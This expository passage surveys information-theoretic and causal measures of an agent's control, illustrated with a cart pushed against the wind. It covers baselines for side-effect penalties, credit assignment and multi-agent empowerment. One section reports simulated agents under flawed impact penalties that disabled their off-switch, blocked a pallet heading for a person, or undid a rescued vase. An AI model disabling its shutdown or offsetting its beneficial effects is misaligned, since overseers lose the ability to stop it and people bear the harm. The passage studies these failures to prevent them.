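The opposite mistake is to see control where there is none. Suppose A's lever is disconnected, but A can see which way the wind is about to blow and always pushes that way. The wind then moves the cart in the direction A pushed, so A appears to be moving it. In the earlier example of a disconnected lever, A pushed after the cart had moved, and directed information was correctly zero. Here A pushes before the cart moves, so directed information is 1.58 bits per round.

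The physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed a widely used relative of directed information called transfer entropy. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted to separate information that one process passes to another from information they share because of a common history. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the amount by which X's past improves a prediction of Y's next value, when Y's own past is already known:

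$$T_{X\to Y}=I(Y_{t+1};\,X_{\le t}\mid Y_{\le t})$$

This measure is also 1.58 bits per round from A's pushes to the cart's positions. The wind drives both the pushes and the positions, and past positions don't reveal what the wind will do next, so the pushes improve the prediction without moving the cart. Dahl's chameleon senator would also score high on this measure.

Schreiber notes that conditioning on a common driver removes its influence if the driver is known. When the record includes the wind, A's pushes add nothing to what the wind already predicts about the cart's position, and the transfer entropy falls to zero. But that zero is weak evidence that A has no effect. Suppose instead that the lever works, the cart is sheltered from the wind, and A still pushes whichever way the wind blows. The record of winds, pushes and positions would be exactly the same, so conditioning on the wind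 would again give zero.

Nobody can condition on an unknown driver. In Schreiber's data from a sleeping patient with breathing interruptions, more information appeared to pass from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but he added that both signals might be responding to an external trigger.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object to transfer entropy even when every variable is observed. They rely mainly on the exclusive-or, a rule whose output is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Many staircases have a lamp wired this way, with one switch at the top and one at the bottom. If two people set the switches at random, the position of either switch alone gives no information about the lamp, but the two positions together determine it. The transfer entropy from each switch to the lamp is therefore zero. Conditioning on the other switch raises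 it to one bit for each switch, although the lamp has only one bit of entropy in total. James and colleagues argue that this bit belongs to both switches jointly and cannot be correctly divided between them.

In James and colleagues' other example, one process feeds back on itself, like a lamp with a pull cord. Each pull switches the lamp on or off, and somebody pulls the cord or not at random. The transfer entropy from cord to lamp is one bit. But the cord's history alone doesn't help predict the lamp's state, so an investigator who started with it and then added the lamp's previous state would credit the whole bit to the lamp. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overstates the flow from the cord. This objection is weaker when applied to control, because a person who can see the lamp does decide whether it will be on.

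Both examples depend on a property of conditional mutual information. Conditioning on Z removes the information about Y that X and Z share, but adds the information that they provide only in combination. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) examines transfer entropy for all sixteen two-input logic gates. Transfer entropy correctly identifies the causes in the six gates where at most one input affects the output. For exclusive-or and its negation, it is zero for both inputs.

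### Setting the action from outside

An intervention avoids the problem of hidden drivers because the agent's action no longer depends on them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for replacing whatever normally sets X with the fixed value x, while every other mechanism stays as it was. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, used this idea to define a measure they call information flow. In its simplest form, for an action a and a resulting state s, it is

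$$I(A\to S)=\sum_{a,s}p(a)\,p(s\mid do(a))\log_2\frac{p(s\mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid do(a'))}$$

Measuring information flow means imposing the actions at random, at their usual frequencies, so that they no longer depend on anything else. The perfect regulator uses its three pushes equally often. Imposing those pushes at random makes the cart move again, and the information flow is 0.61 bits, the same as for an agent that ignores the wind when it pushes in these same conditions. The information flow for the disconnected lever is zero.

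Ay and Polani also allow an investigator to impose other variables to isolate a direct effect. In one of their examples, a random bit is copied to two parts of a system, and a third part computes the exclusive-or of the copies. The copies always agree, so the output is always 0, like the position of a perfectly regulated cart. But if an investigator fixes one copy and varies the original bit, the output varies too, and the flow is one bit.

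They also describe two machines that no observer could tell apart. Each sends one random bit to both X and Y. Z copies X in the first machine, while in the second it copies X only when X and Y agree and is otherwise random. Because X and Y always agree, the two machines produce identical records. But when Y is set by intervention, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first machine and 0.31 bits in the second.

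Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, intervene on the connection instead of the variable. They treat each causal arrow as a wire, cut it, and feed the loose end with random values that occur as often as the real ones did. The strength of the arrow from X to Y, where Z is Y's other cause, measures how far the cut changes the system's behaviour:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y}=\sum_{x,y,z}P(x,y,z)\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}P(x')\,P(y\mid x',z)}$$

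They compare this to redistributing a vaccine at random among patients, regardless of their age or whether they asked for it. In the cart example, when the wind is +1, the regulator pushes −1 and the cart always ends at 0. After the cut, the cart receives a random push and ends at 0 a third of the time. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 3. The same holds for the other two winds, so the arrow's strength is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

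The table compares the measures over one round, starting from 0, in a wind that is −1, 0 or +1 at random.

| What A does | Mutual information of push and position | Information flow | Information flow with wind imposed | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the wind and cancels it | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Sees the wind and pushes with it | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Pushes at random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
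| Pushes with the wind, lever disconnected | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pushes +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Causal strength distinguishes the working lever from the disconnected one whenever A's pushes vary. Information flow with the wind imposed does not detect the regulator, because fixing the wind also fixes A's push. But causal strength is the same whether A cancels the wind or doubles its effect, so it measures influence, not control. Like effective empowerment, it is zero for an agent that never varies its push. Janzing and colleagues chose this because they wanted to measure actual rather than potential influence.

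Causal strengths are not shares of a total either. In the regulator's case, the wind's arrow also has a strength of 1.58 bits, but cutting both arrows together gives 1.58 bits rather than their sum, 3.17. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) warns against interpreting an arrow's strength as a variable's contribution, and notes that Janzing and colleagues never intended it to be read that way.

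Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) argue in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* that transfer entropy and information flow answer different questions. They tested both on a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that each update based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under the rule they used, most of the row repeats a regular pattern, and small irregularities called gliders travel across it. In the regular parts, transfer entropy was close to zero because each cell's past already predicted its future. Information flow was about as high there as in the gliders, because changing a cell would have changed its neighbour. For influence passing one cell to the right, transfer entropy averaged 0.08 bits over the whole run, and information flow averaged 0.52 bits. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend finding the causes with information flow first, then using transfer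 entropy to study what they transmit. The first step matters more for measuring control, because an entirely predictable system can still respond to every intervention.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that intervening disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed one. A cart pushed at random does behave very differently from the cart that A was holding still. This is a serious problem for measuring how much information flows in normal operation, but a less serious one for measuring control, which concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently.

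### What a record can still identify

When nobody can intervene, the record is enough if the agent's actions vary for reasons unrelated to the system. In the table, mutual information equals information flow for the agent that pushes at random. *Directed Information* (2026) shows more generally that the average gap between observing an agent's actions and setting them equals the information that flows back from the states to the actions. When this feedback is small, according to *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011), an investigator can reliably identify causal effects without an experiment. But the record has to include all the common causes of the actions and the states. If A's lever is disconnected and A follows an unseen wind, its pushes don't depend on earlier positions, so the feedback is zero, but the apparent effect is still false.

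If the wind is in the record, the investigator can compare different pushes in the same wind and then average over winds. Pearl's name for this is back-door adjustment:

$$p(s\mid do(a))=\sum_w p(s\mid a,w)\,p(w)$$

Lizier and Prokopenko point out that the method works only if every relevant combination has occurred. The perfect regulator produces only three of the nine combinations of wind and push, so we can't tell from its record how much it controls.

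A regulator's control is easier to measure when the regulator sometimes fails to act. If A dozes off in one round in ten, the cart moves in two thirds of those rounds and in none of the others. Comparing the two sets of rounds reveals the effect of A's pushing, as long as the lapses are unrelated to the wind. If A dozed only in calm rounds, the cart would again never move.

Such lapses are less helpful when agents anticipate one another. Herbert Simon's 1953 paper *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* discusses this problem. Someone who expects to be punished for an action may never take it, so the punishment never happens. On the cart, suppose the day is calm and B knows that A would undo any push. B doesn't push, A doesn't respond, and the record contains only zeros. Simon thought power could become observable when people's expectations are wrong. If B once mistakenly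 believed that A was asleep, B's push and A's response would both appear in the record.

When many agents influence each other at once, even a record full of variation may not be enough. The economist Charles Manski called one such case the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Suppose a pupil's grade y depends on the class's average grade ȳ, on the family's income z, on the average income z̄ in the class, and on chance u:

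$$y=\beta\bar y+\gamma\bar z+\eta z+u$$

Averaging over the class and solving for ȳ gives ȳ = (γ + η)z̄/(1 − β). The average grade is then just a multiple of average income, and putting it back into the first equation gives

$$y=\frac{\gamma+\beta\eta}{1-\beta}\,\bar z+\eta z+u$$

When η = 1, the fraction is 1 in two different cases. In the first, pupils respond to their classmates' grades with β = 0.5 and average income has no effect of its own. In the second, pupils ignore their classmates' grades and average income has an effect of γ = 1. An investigator can't distinguish these cases by observing more pupils or classes without a further assumption, such as that average income has no direct effect.

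Friends raise a different problem because they choose each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2011), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends who jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, the bridge may have been collapsing, or they may have become friends because both like thrills. If an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and what they do, researchers generally can't separate influence from similarity, even if the record shows who acted first. Recording the trait would solve this. When universities assign roommates by lottery, they also remove the similarity that comes from choosing friends, but Manski's problem remains because a student is exposed to a roommate's grades and background together.

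## What would have happened without the agent?

An investigator who can set A's pushes freely still has to choose what to compare the results with. Any statement about an agent's effect compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently or been absent. Researchers call this imagined course of events the baseline. Several baselines are reasonable, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same agent.

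Suppose a steady wind shifts the cart by +1 every round, A pushes it by −1 every round, and B is idle. After ten rounds the cart is still at 0.

| Baseline | Where the baseline puts the cart after ten rounds | A's effect on the position |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 0 | 0 |
| A never pushes | 10 | −10 |
| A skips only the tenth push | 1 | −1 |
| A makes its average push in the tenth round | 0 | 0 |
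| A pushes −1, 0 or +1 at random throughout | 10 on average, but anywhere from 0 to 20 | −10 on average |

If we compare the cart with its starting state, we attribute every change to A. The cart hasn't moved, so A appears to have had no effect. If A had let go, the cart would be at 10, and by the same comparison we would attribute all ten steps to A.

Comparing A's push with its own average push gives zero, because A makes the same push in every round. If A were cancelling a random wind, its pushes would average 0, so comparing a push with the average would be the same as comparing it with no push.

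*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) suggests a random policy as one possible reference for measuring an assistant's effect on a bystander. A random policy is not entirely neutral, because random actions have effects of their own. Measured against it, someone who sits quietly in a china shop gets credit for every plate that a person moving at random would have broken.

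When the wind is random, the investigator also has to decide whether the baseline keeps the winds that actually blew. Averaged over all possible winds, the cart would be at 0 without A, so an agent that cancels every gust seems to have no effect. But if the actual gusts added up to 4, the cart would have ended at 4 without A, and A's effect was −4. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, keep what the record reveals about chance. They define the total counterfactual effect of an alternative action a as

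$$\mathrm{TCFE}=\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)$$

Here τ is the trajectory that occurred, Y(τ) is its outcome, and Y_a is the outcome if the agent had taken action a instead. They mostly use the action the agent actually took as the reference, but any valid action could serve.

This kind of comparison needs more than data. Suppose A pushed +1 and the cart ended at 1. Perhaps A's lever is disconnected and the wind moves the cart by −1 or +1 at random. Or perhaps there is no wind, and a coin toss in each round decides whether the lever is reversed. If A only ever pushes −1 or +1, both explanations predict the same results, even in an experiment. But if A had pushed −1 in that round, the cart would still have ended at 1 with the disconnected lever, and at −1 with the reversible one. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a definite answer by assuming that the unseen chance variables are independent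 and adding a condition that restricts the possible counterfactuals but not the possible records.

### Blame for changes that happen anyway

The most detailed work on baselines comes from researchers who want artificial agents to do a task without needless side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They usually subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

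Here s′ is the baseline state, d is some measure of how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Training agents on this reward is a good way to test baselines, because a poor baseline leads to strange behaviour.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by which states have become harder to reach. They write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x, which is the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get there. With γ = 1, it is simply the best chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

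$$\text{relative reachability}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\;R(s';y)-R(s;y)\big)$$

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all m states y of the system.

Suppose the cart's track has only five positions, 0 to 4, and position 4 is a pit that the cart can't leave. A wind of +1 blows for four rounds and then stops. If A does nothing, the cart falls into the pit and can no longer reach the other four positions. Measured against the starting state, relative reachability is 4/5, or 0.8, which wrongly attributes the wind's effect to A. Relative reachability is zero when the baseline is inaction.

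Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so agents with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt. When the baseline was inaction, they left it there.

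Relative reachability is closely related to empowerment, but it depends on which states the agent can reach as well as how many. If the agent swapped the sushi for a vase, its empowerment might not change, because it would lose some reachable states and gain as many others. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on lost empowerment would therefore miss the sushi's destruction.

Using inaction throughout as the baseline has its own problem, called offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back. The same thing can happen on the track with the pit. If A holds the cart at 0 until the wind stops, and the penalty counts gains in reachability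 as well as losses, A keeps incurring a penalty of 0.8 until it lets the cart go into the pit.

But this is a fault in the penalty, not the measurement. The agent saved the vase, and the inaction baseline correctly counts that as the agent's effect. Anyone who wants to measure an agent's effects rather than discourage them has less reason to give up this baseline.

Offsetting can also be good. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out, because the wind might otherwise knock over a vase inside. They think offsetting is desirable when it undoes something the agent did only as a means, and undesirable when it undoes the purpose of the task. However, Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that reversing a change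 made long ago can cause severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on it.

The meaning of inaction isn't always clear, either. Krakovna and colleagues use a policy of always choosing an action that does nothing. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had instead imagined that nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues explain that the two differ because an agent's presence can affect its surroundings. In the earlier example, B never pushes because A would undo it. B still doesn't push if A sits idle, but would push if A had never been there.

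In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the world without the agent its own transition probabilities. This baseline includes what people would go on doing without the agent. Falling below it could mean anything from a broken vase to a disaster, so they add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a state picked at random at every step. How far an agent's results fall from the baseline towards this second value shows how much of the benefit of earlier human activity the agent has undone.

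Inaction may also be a poor baseline for an agent that is already in charge of something. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Against that baseline, a driver who steers normally prevents a crash at every moment, and spilling coffee in the car counts as having no effect because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues, who gave this example, found it hard to define such a baseline without referring to a particular task.

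### One step at a time

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a stepwise inaction baseline to remove the reason for offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so the baseline includes everything the agent did earlier. A 2025 paper, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, adopts the same baseline, partly because the agent is then not penalized for inaction and is never penalized twice for one action.

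Turner and colleagues combine it with a measure they call attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals and compute Q(s, a) for each, which is the most reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a now. The penalty is the total change compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

This penalty depends on how an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve goals, so it comes close to measuring the control the agent gains or loses by acting. The extra goals don't have to be meaningful, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. In their tests, as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

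The method counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, to cover cases such as disabling an off-switch. An agent about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. In simulations, a version that counted only losses disabled the switch. A version that used the starting state as its baseline also disabled it, and blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. A version that used inaction throughout as its baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt. The full method did none of these things.

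The full method had to look further ahead, however, because looking only one step ahead can make a large effect seem tiny. Suppose an extra goal gives the agent one unit of reward for every step it stays on, and each step's delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.996. The agent has two steps to disable the switch. Staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 units. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and collect 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is the difference between the two, which is only 1. Turner and colleagues solved this by assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards in either case. The agent then stays on forever if it disables the switch now and is switched off if it doesn't, so the penalty is close to 250.

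Naiff and Goel describe a problem that looking ahead doesn't solve. The measure covers only what the agent itself could do, so the agent may be able to build a helper it doesn't control and let the helper gain power instead.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives an example where looking ahead isn't enough either. A driver accelerates, and the car then moves at a constant speed by default. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the driver accelerates, they incur the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. After that, driving on is the default, so running the light adds no further penalty, and stopping might add one.

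For measurement, there is a simple way around this. Let Vₜ be the outcome if the agent does what it actually did for t steps and then does nothing, with chance held fixed. The effect of step t is Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, and over T steps these effects add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1})=V_T-V_0$$

which is the effect compared with inaction throughout. A driver who accelerates and then stops has effects of −1 life and +1 life, for a total of zero. A driver who runs the light has −1 and 0. Each of A's ten pushes against the steady wind changes the cart's final position by −1, which adds up to −10. So the two inaction baselines agree, provided the investigator follows each effect to the end and keeps its sign. A penalty that makes every change count against the agent can't let a later action cancel an earlier one.

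### Skill and luck

A similar sum can separate the agent's actions from chance. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as an imaginary second player, nature, which picks the next state after each of the agent's actions. The return G is the total reward over a run, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. Let V(s) be the return that an agent with policy π can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the return it can expect if it first takes action a. Then

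$$G=V(s_0)+\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(A_t+\gamma B_t\big)$$

$$A_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t),\qquad B_t=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]$$

A_t is how much better or worse the agent's action was than its average action in that state. B_t is how much better or worse the next state was than expected. Pan and Schölkopf call A_t skill and B_t luck. In a fair lottery, for example, every choice of numbers has the same expected return, so a winner's skill is zero and the draw counts as luck.

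For a two-step example, suppose A pushes the cart by +1 or leaves it alone in each of two rounds, with equal probability. After each choice, the wind shifts the cart by +1 or leaves it alone, again with equal probability. A wins, with a return of 1, if the cart ends at 3 or further right. There is no discounting, so V is simply A's chance of winning. One run might go like this:

| Event | Chance of winning afterwards | Change |
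|---|---|---|
| Start | 5/16 | |
| A pushes | 8/16 | +3/16 skill |
| The wind does nothing | 4/16 | −4/16 luck |
| A pushes | 8/16 | +4/16 skill |
| The wind blows | 16/16 | +8/16 luck |

The return of 1 therefore consists of 5/16 that A could expect from the start, 7/16 from skill and 4/16 from luck.

These figures also depend on a baseline, namely the policy π. If A had always pushed as a matter of habit, its chance of winning would have been 12/16 from the start. The same run would then contain no skill at all, because each push was exactly what A would do on average. The formula also works with a policy that A doesn't follow. If the reference policy is never to push, the starting chance is zero, and skill accounts for 12/16. (Luck happens to be 4/16 in all three cases.)

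An agent that sees every gust and always cancels it scores zero for both skill and luck. It always acts as it usually does, and the wind never changes its expected return, so the whole return falls under V(s₀). Effective empowerment also failed to detect this kind of control, and comparing the agent with a policy of inaction fixes the problem here too.

Anything outside the agent counts as nature. That includes B when its policy is fixed, so B's unpredictable responses appear as A's luck.

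### Sensitivity without control

A large difference from the baseline doesn't mean that the agent chose the result. The doubling map is a simple system that shows why. Take the numbers from 0 to 1 and join the ends to form a circle. At each step, double the number and drop any whole part:

$$x\to 2x \bmod 1$$

For example, 0.3 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.2. A small shift also doubles at every step. If an agent shifts x by 2⁻²⁰, roughly one millionth, the shift grows to one half after 19 steps, and the state is then on the opposite side of the circle from where it would have been.

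Suppose the agent knows x only to within 0.001. The interval of possible values is then 0.002 wide. It also doubles at each step, so it covers the entire circle after nine steps and has wrapped around more than a thousand times after 19. The agent knows that its push moved the state to the opposite side, but it can't tell which side that is. As far as it knows, the state is about equally likely to be anywhere, whether or not it pushes. Its push has the largest effect possible on a circle, but its empowerment over 19 steps, computed from what it knows, is practically zero.

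To bring the state within 0.01 of a chosen point after 19 steps, the agent would have to know x to within about 0.00000002. Feedback would give the agent control, even though the system would be just as sensitive. If the agent got a new reading at each step, still accurate only to 0.001, and could make pushes of up to 0.003, it could keep a state that starts close to 0 within 0.002 of 0 indefinitely.

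Weather is sensitive in a similar way. Naiff and Goel describe how lifting a finger could alter the weather, which could delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. Lindner and colleagues explain how this sensitivity affects an agent that is penalized for every deviation from a baseline. Almost any action appears to have an enormous effect, so either the agent does nothing or the penalty is too weak to prevent real harm. An agent that is better at predicting consequences has an even stronger reason not to act. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, because small disturbances eventually change large features too.

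Naiff and Goel argue that only predictable effects should count. The agent would compare its own model's predictions with and without the action. On the doubling map, the push then has almost no measured effect if the agent knows x to within 0.001, and an effect of one half if it knows x exactly. This makes sense for measuring control, because the push is the same in both cases but only an agent that knows x exactly can use it to choose where the state lands. This measure is less suitable for assigning blame, because an agent could reduce its measured effect by staying ignorant.

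### When several agents cause one outcome

Removing one agent at a time can also hide a group's combined effect. Suppose three people vote on a proposal that needs two votes, and all three support it. If any one of them had stayed away, it would still have passed. By this test no voter made a difference, although the proposal passed only because of their votes. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The same thing happens with the cart if A and B each apply a brake strong enough to hold it alone.

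The test itself has a long history in the design of groups of agents. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, studied 168 agents that decide each week whether to go to a bar with limited room. If every agent receives the group's overall result as its reward, it learns little about its own choice, because 167 others affect the result too. They instead subtracted the result the group would have had with that agent's move replaced by a fixed one. Researchers now call this a difference reward:

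$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i},c_i)$$

Here z lists every agent's moves, G is the group's result, z₋ᵢ lists the moves of every agent except i, and cᵢ is the fixed substitute. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant that compares the agent's action with its average action, as in the fourth row of the baseline table.

The choice of substitute doesn't distort the agent's incentives. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that, in general, the subtracted term depends only on the other agents' moves, so agent i can raise its own reward only by raising the group's result. But the substitute does change the measured effect. In one round against the steady wind, A's push of −1 has an effect of −1 compared with not pushing, −2 compared with pushing +1, and 0 compared with pushing −1. A designer who wants agents to learn can tolerate this,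 but anyone measuring A's effect has to justify the substitute.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley also introduced in 1953, divides a group's result among its members. It needs a number v(S) for every subset S of the n agents, giving the result if only those agents take part. The agents then join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes on joining. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

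$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

With three voters, whoever joins second turns a losing group into a winning one. Each voter is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The values always add up to the group's result minus the result if nobody took part.

The Banzhaf measure, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, gives every combination of the other agents the same weight:

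$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

For a vote, the Banzhaf value is the probability that a voter is decisive if everyone else tosses a fair coin. In a three-voter majority vote, the other two voters split in two of four cases, so each voter scores 1/2. Dahl's subtraction gives the same number if it uses interventions instead of observations. If the others toss coins, the proposal passes with probability 3/4 when a voter supports it and 1/4 when that voter opposes it, a difference of 1/2. Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the result (here they add up to 1.5), because they measure how often each agent is decisive and don't divide the credit among agents.

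| Situation | Difference reward of each agent | Shapley value | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters, all in favour | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 101 voters, all in favour | 0 | about 0.01 | about 0.08 |
| Two brakes, either of which holds the cart | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A heavy cart that moves only if both agents push | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last two rows describe very different kinds of control. With two brakes, either agent alone can hold the cart still, but neither alone can release it. The heavy cart moves only if both agents take part, so either can prevent it from moving. Difference rewards distinguish the two cases because they compare what happened with one nearby alternative. The Shapley and Banzhaf values don't distinguish them, because they average over situations with and without the other agent's participation.

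A related objection is that some of these situations may never occur. If two of the three voters always vote together, the remaining voter can never decide anything, but still has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf score of 1/2. If each of 101 voters independently supports a proposal with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance that one vote decides falls from about 8 per cent to 1 per cent. A defender can reply that the values describe how much power the voting rule gives a voter, which doesn't depend on anyone's habits. That is a good reason to use them to compare constitutions, but a weaker reason to use them to measure how much a particular agent controls when the others behave in known ways.

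Both values still need a baseline, because v(S) depends on what happens when an agent is missing. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies the Shapley value to teams of language models. It replays a recorded run up to a missing agent's first turn, then has the remaining agents generate new responses while the missing one does nothing or follows a frozen reference policy. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the actions in one trajectory as the members of the group and replaces missing actions with samples from a baseline policy.

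Computing the values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets grows from eight for three agents to more than 10³⁰ for 101. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents its credits as approximate Shapley values but calculates them by removing one agent from a finished run. This is in effect a difference reward, which would give each voter in the 3–0 vote zero instead of 1/3. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found difference rewards more useful than approximate Shapley values for teams of language models, but recommends the Shapley value when fairness matters most and the budget allows. These results are about which signal helps a team, so they don't establish which number best describes an agent's control.

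The Shapley value can treat the wind as a member of the group, but it doesn't always divide a trajectory into percentage shares. For the cart that A holds still for ten rounds, v is 0 with neither of them, 10 with the wind alone, −10 with A's pushes alone, and 0 with both. The wind's Shapley value is therefore 10 and A's is −10. These add up to the cart's actual movement, which is zero, so neither has a percentage share of it. The values also depend on why A pushes. If A pushes only in response to the wind, it would leave the cart alone on a calm day, so v for A alone becomes 0. A's value is then −5 and the wind's is 5, although both did exactly the same things in all ten rounds.

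## How much control is left when other agents act too?

Most of the figures for A's empowerment so far assumed that B was idle, but A's empowerment depends on B's policy. From A's side, B is part of the channel between A's pushes and the cart, so a change in B's policy can change A's empowerment even if A and the cart stay the same. By design, A's own policy doesn't affect its empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) likens this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

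Take one round on a calm day. A's sensor reads the cart's final position, and B might follow any of four policies:

- B idles. A can choose among three positions and has 1.58 bits, as before.
- B pushes −1, 0 or +1 at random. This has the same effect as the random wind, so A is left with two thirds of a bit.
- B sees each push and cancels it. The cart always ends at 0, so A has no empowerment.
- B copies each push. The cart ends at −2, 0 or 2, which are still three different positions, so A has 1.58 bits again.

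If B copies A's push, the cart moves twice as far, but on a calm day A gains no control because it still has only three choices. When the wind blows at random, the extra distance makes A's pushes easier to tell apart from the wind. B can help even more by working out the wind from A's push and the cart's position, then cancelling it.

| What B does | A's empowerment, calm day | A's empowerment, random wind |
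|---|---|---|
| Idles | 1.58 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Pushes at random | 0.67 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Cancels A's push | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Copies A's push | 1.58 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Cancels the wind, if any | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

B can greatly reduce A's control without opposing it every time. If B tosses a coin on a calm day and cancels A's push only on heads, A has 0.58 bits of control, less than when B pushes at random. If A could see the coin before pushing, it would have 1.58 bits half the time and none the other half, an average of 0.79 bits.

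The result again depends on what A's sensor reads. If it also read B's pushes, A would have 1.58 bits even against a B that cancels every push, because B's push would reveal A's. But those bits would measure A's influence over B's choices, and the cart still wouldn't move.

All these figures describe what A controls given what B actually does. What A could force no matter what B did is a different quantity, and so is what A could achieve with B's help.

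### What an agent can guarantee

Game theorists call an agent effective for a set of outcomes if it has a strategy that keeps the outcome in that set whatever the others do. On a calm day, A can guarantee that the cart ends at 0, 1 or 2 by pushing +1, at −1, 0 or 1 by not pushing, and at −2, −1 or 0 by pushing −1. It can't guarantee a smaller set. All three sets contain 0, so A can't prevent the cart from ending at 0.

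B moves last and can guarantee more. It can make the cart end at 0, or make it end at either −1 or 1. In this game, both agents see all earlier moves and nothing happens by chance. In any such game, for any set of positions, either A can force the cart to end in the set or B can force it to end outside.

That stops being true if A and B push at the same moment. A can't guarantee that the cart ends at 0, and B can't be sure of preventing it. But by choosing its push at random, A can still guarantee that the cart ends at 0 with probability 1/3, whatever B does. B can keep the probability from going any higher by randomising in the same way.

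The gap between what A can reach and what it can guarantee widens over more rounds. With B idle, A can choose among seven positions after three rounds and 201 after a hundred. If B moves second and may do anything, A can guarantee only a range of three positions in both cases, such as −1 to 1, by pushing the cart back towards the middle of the range every round. This guarantee matters a lot because B could otherwise take the cart 100 steps away in 100 rounds. Empowerment doesn't capture it at all. A's empowerment against the worst possible B is zero, because B can always bring the cart to 0, which lies in every range that A can guarantee.

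### Fixing another player's score

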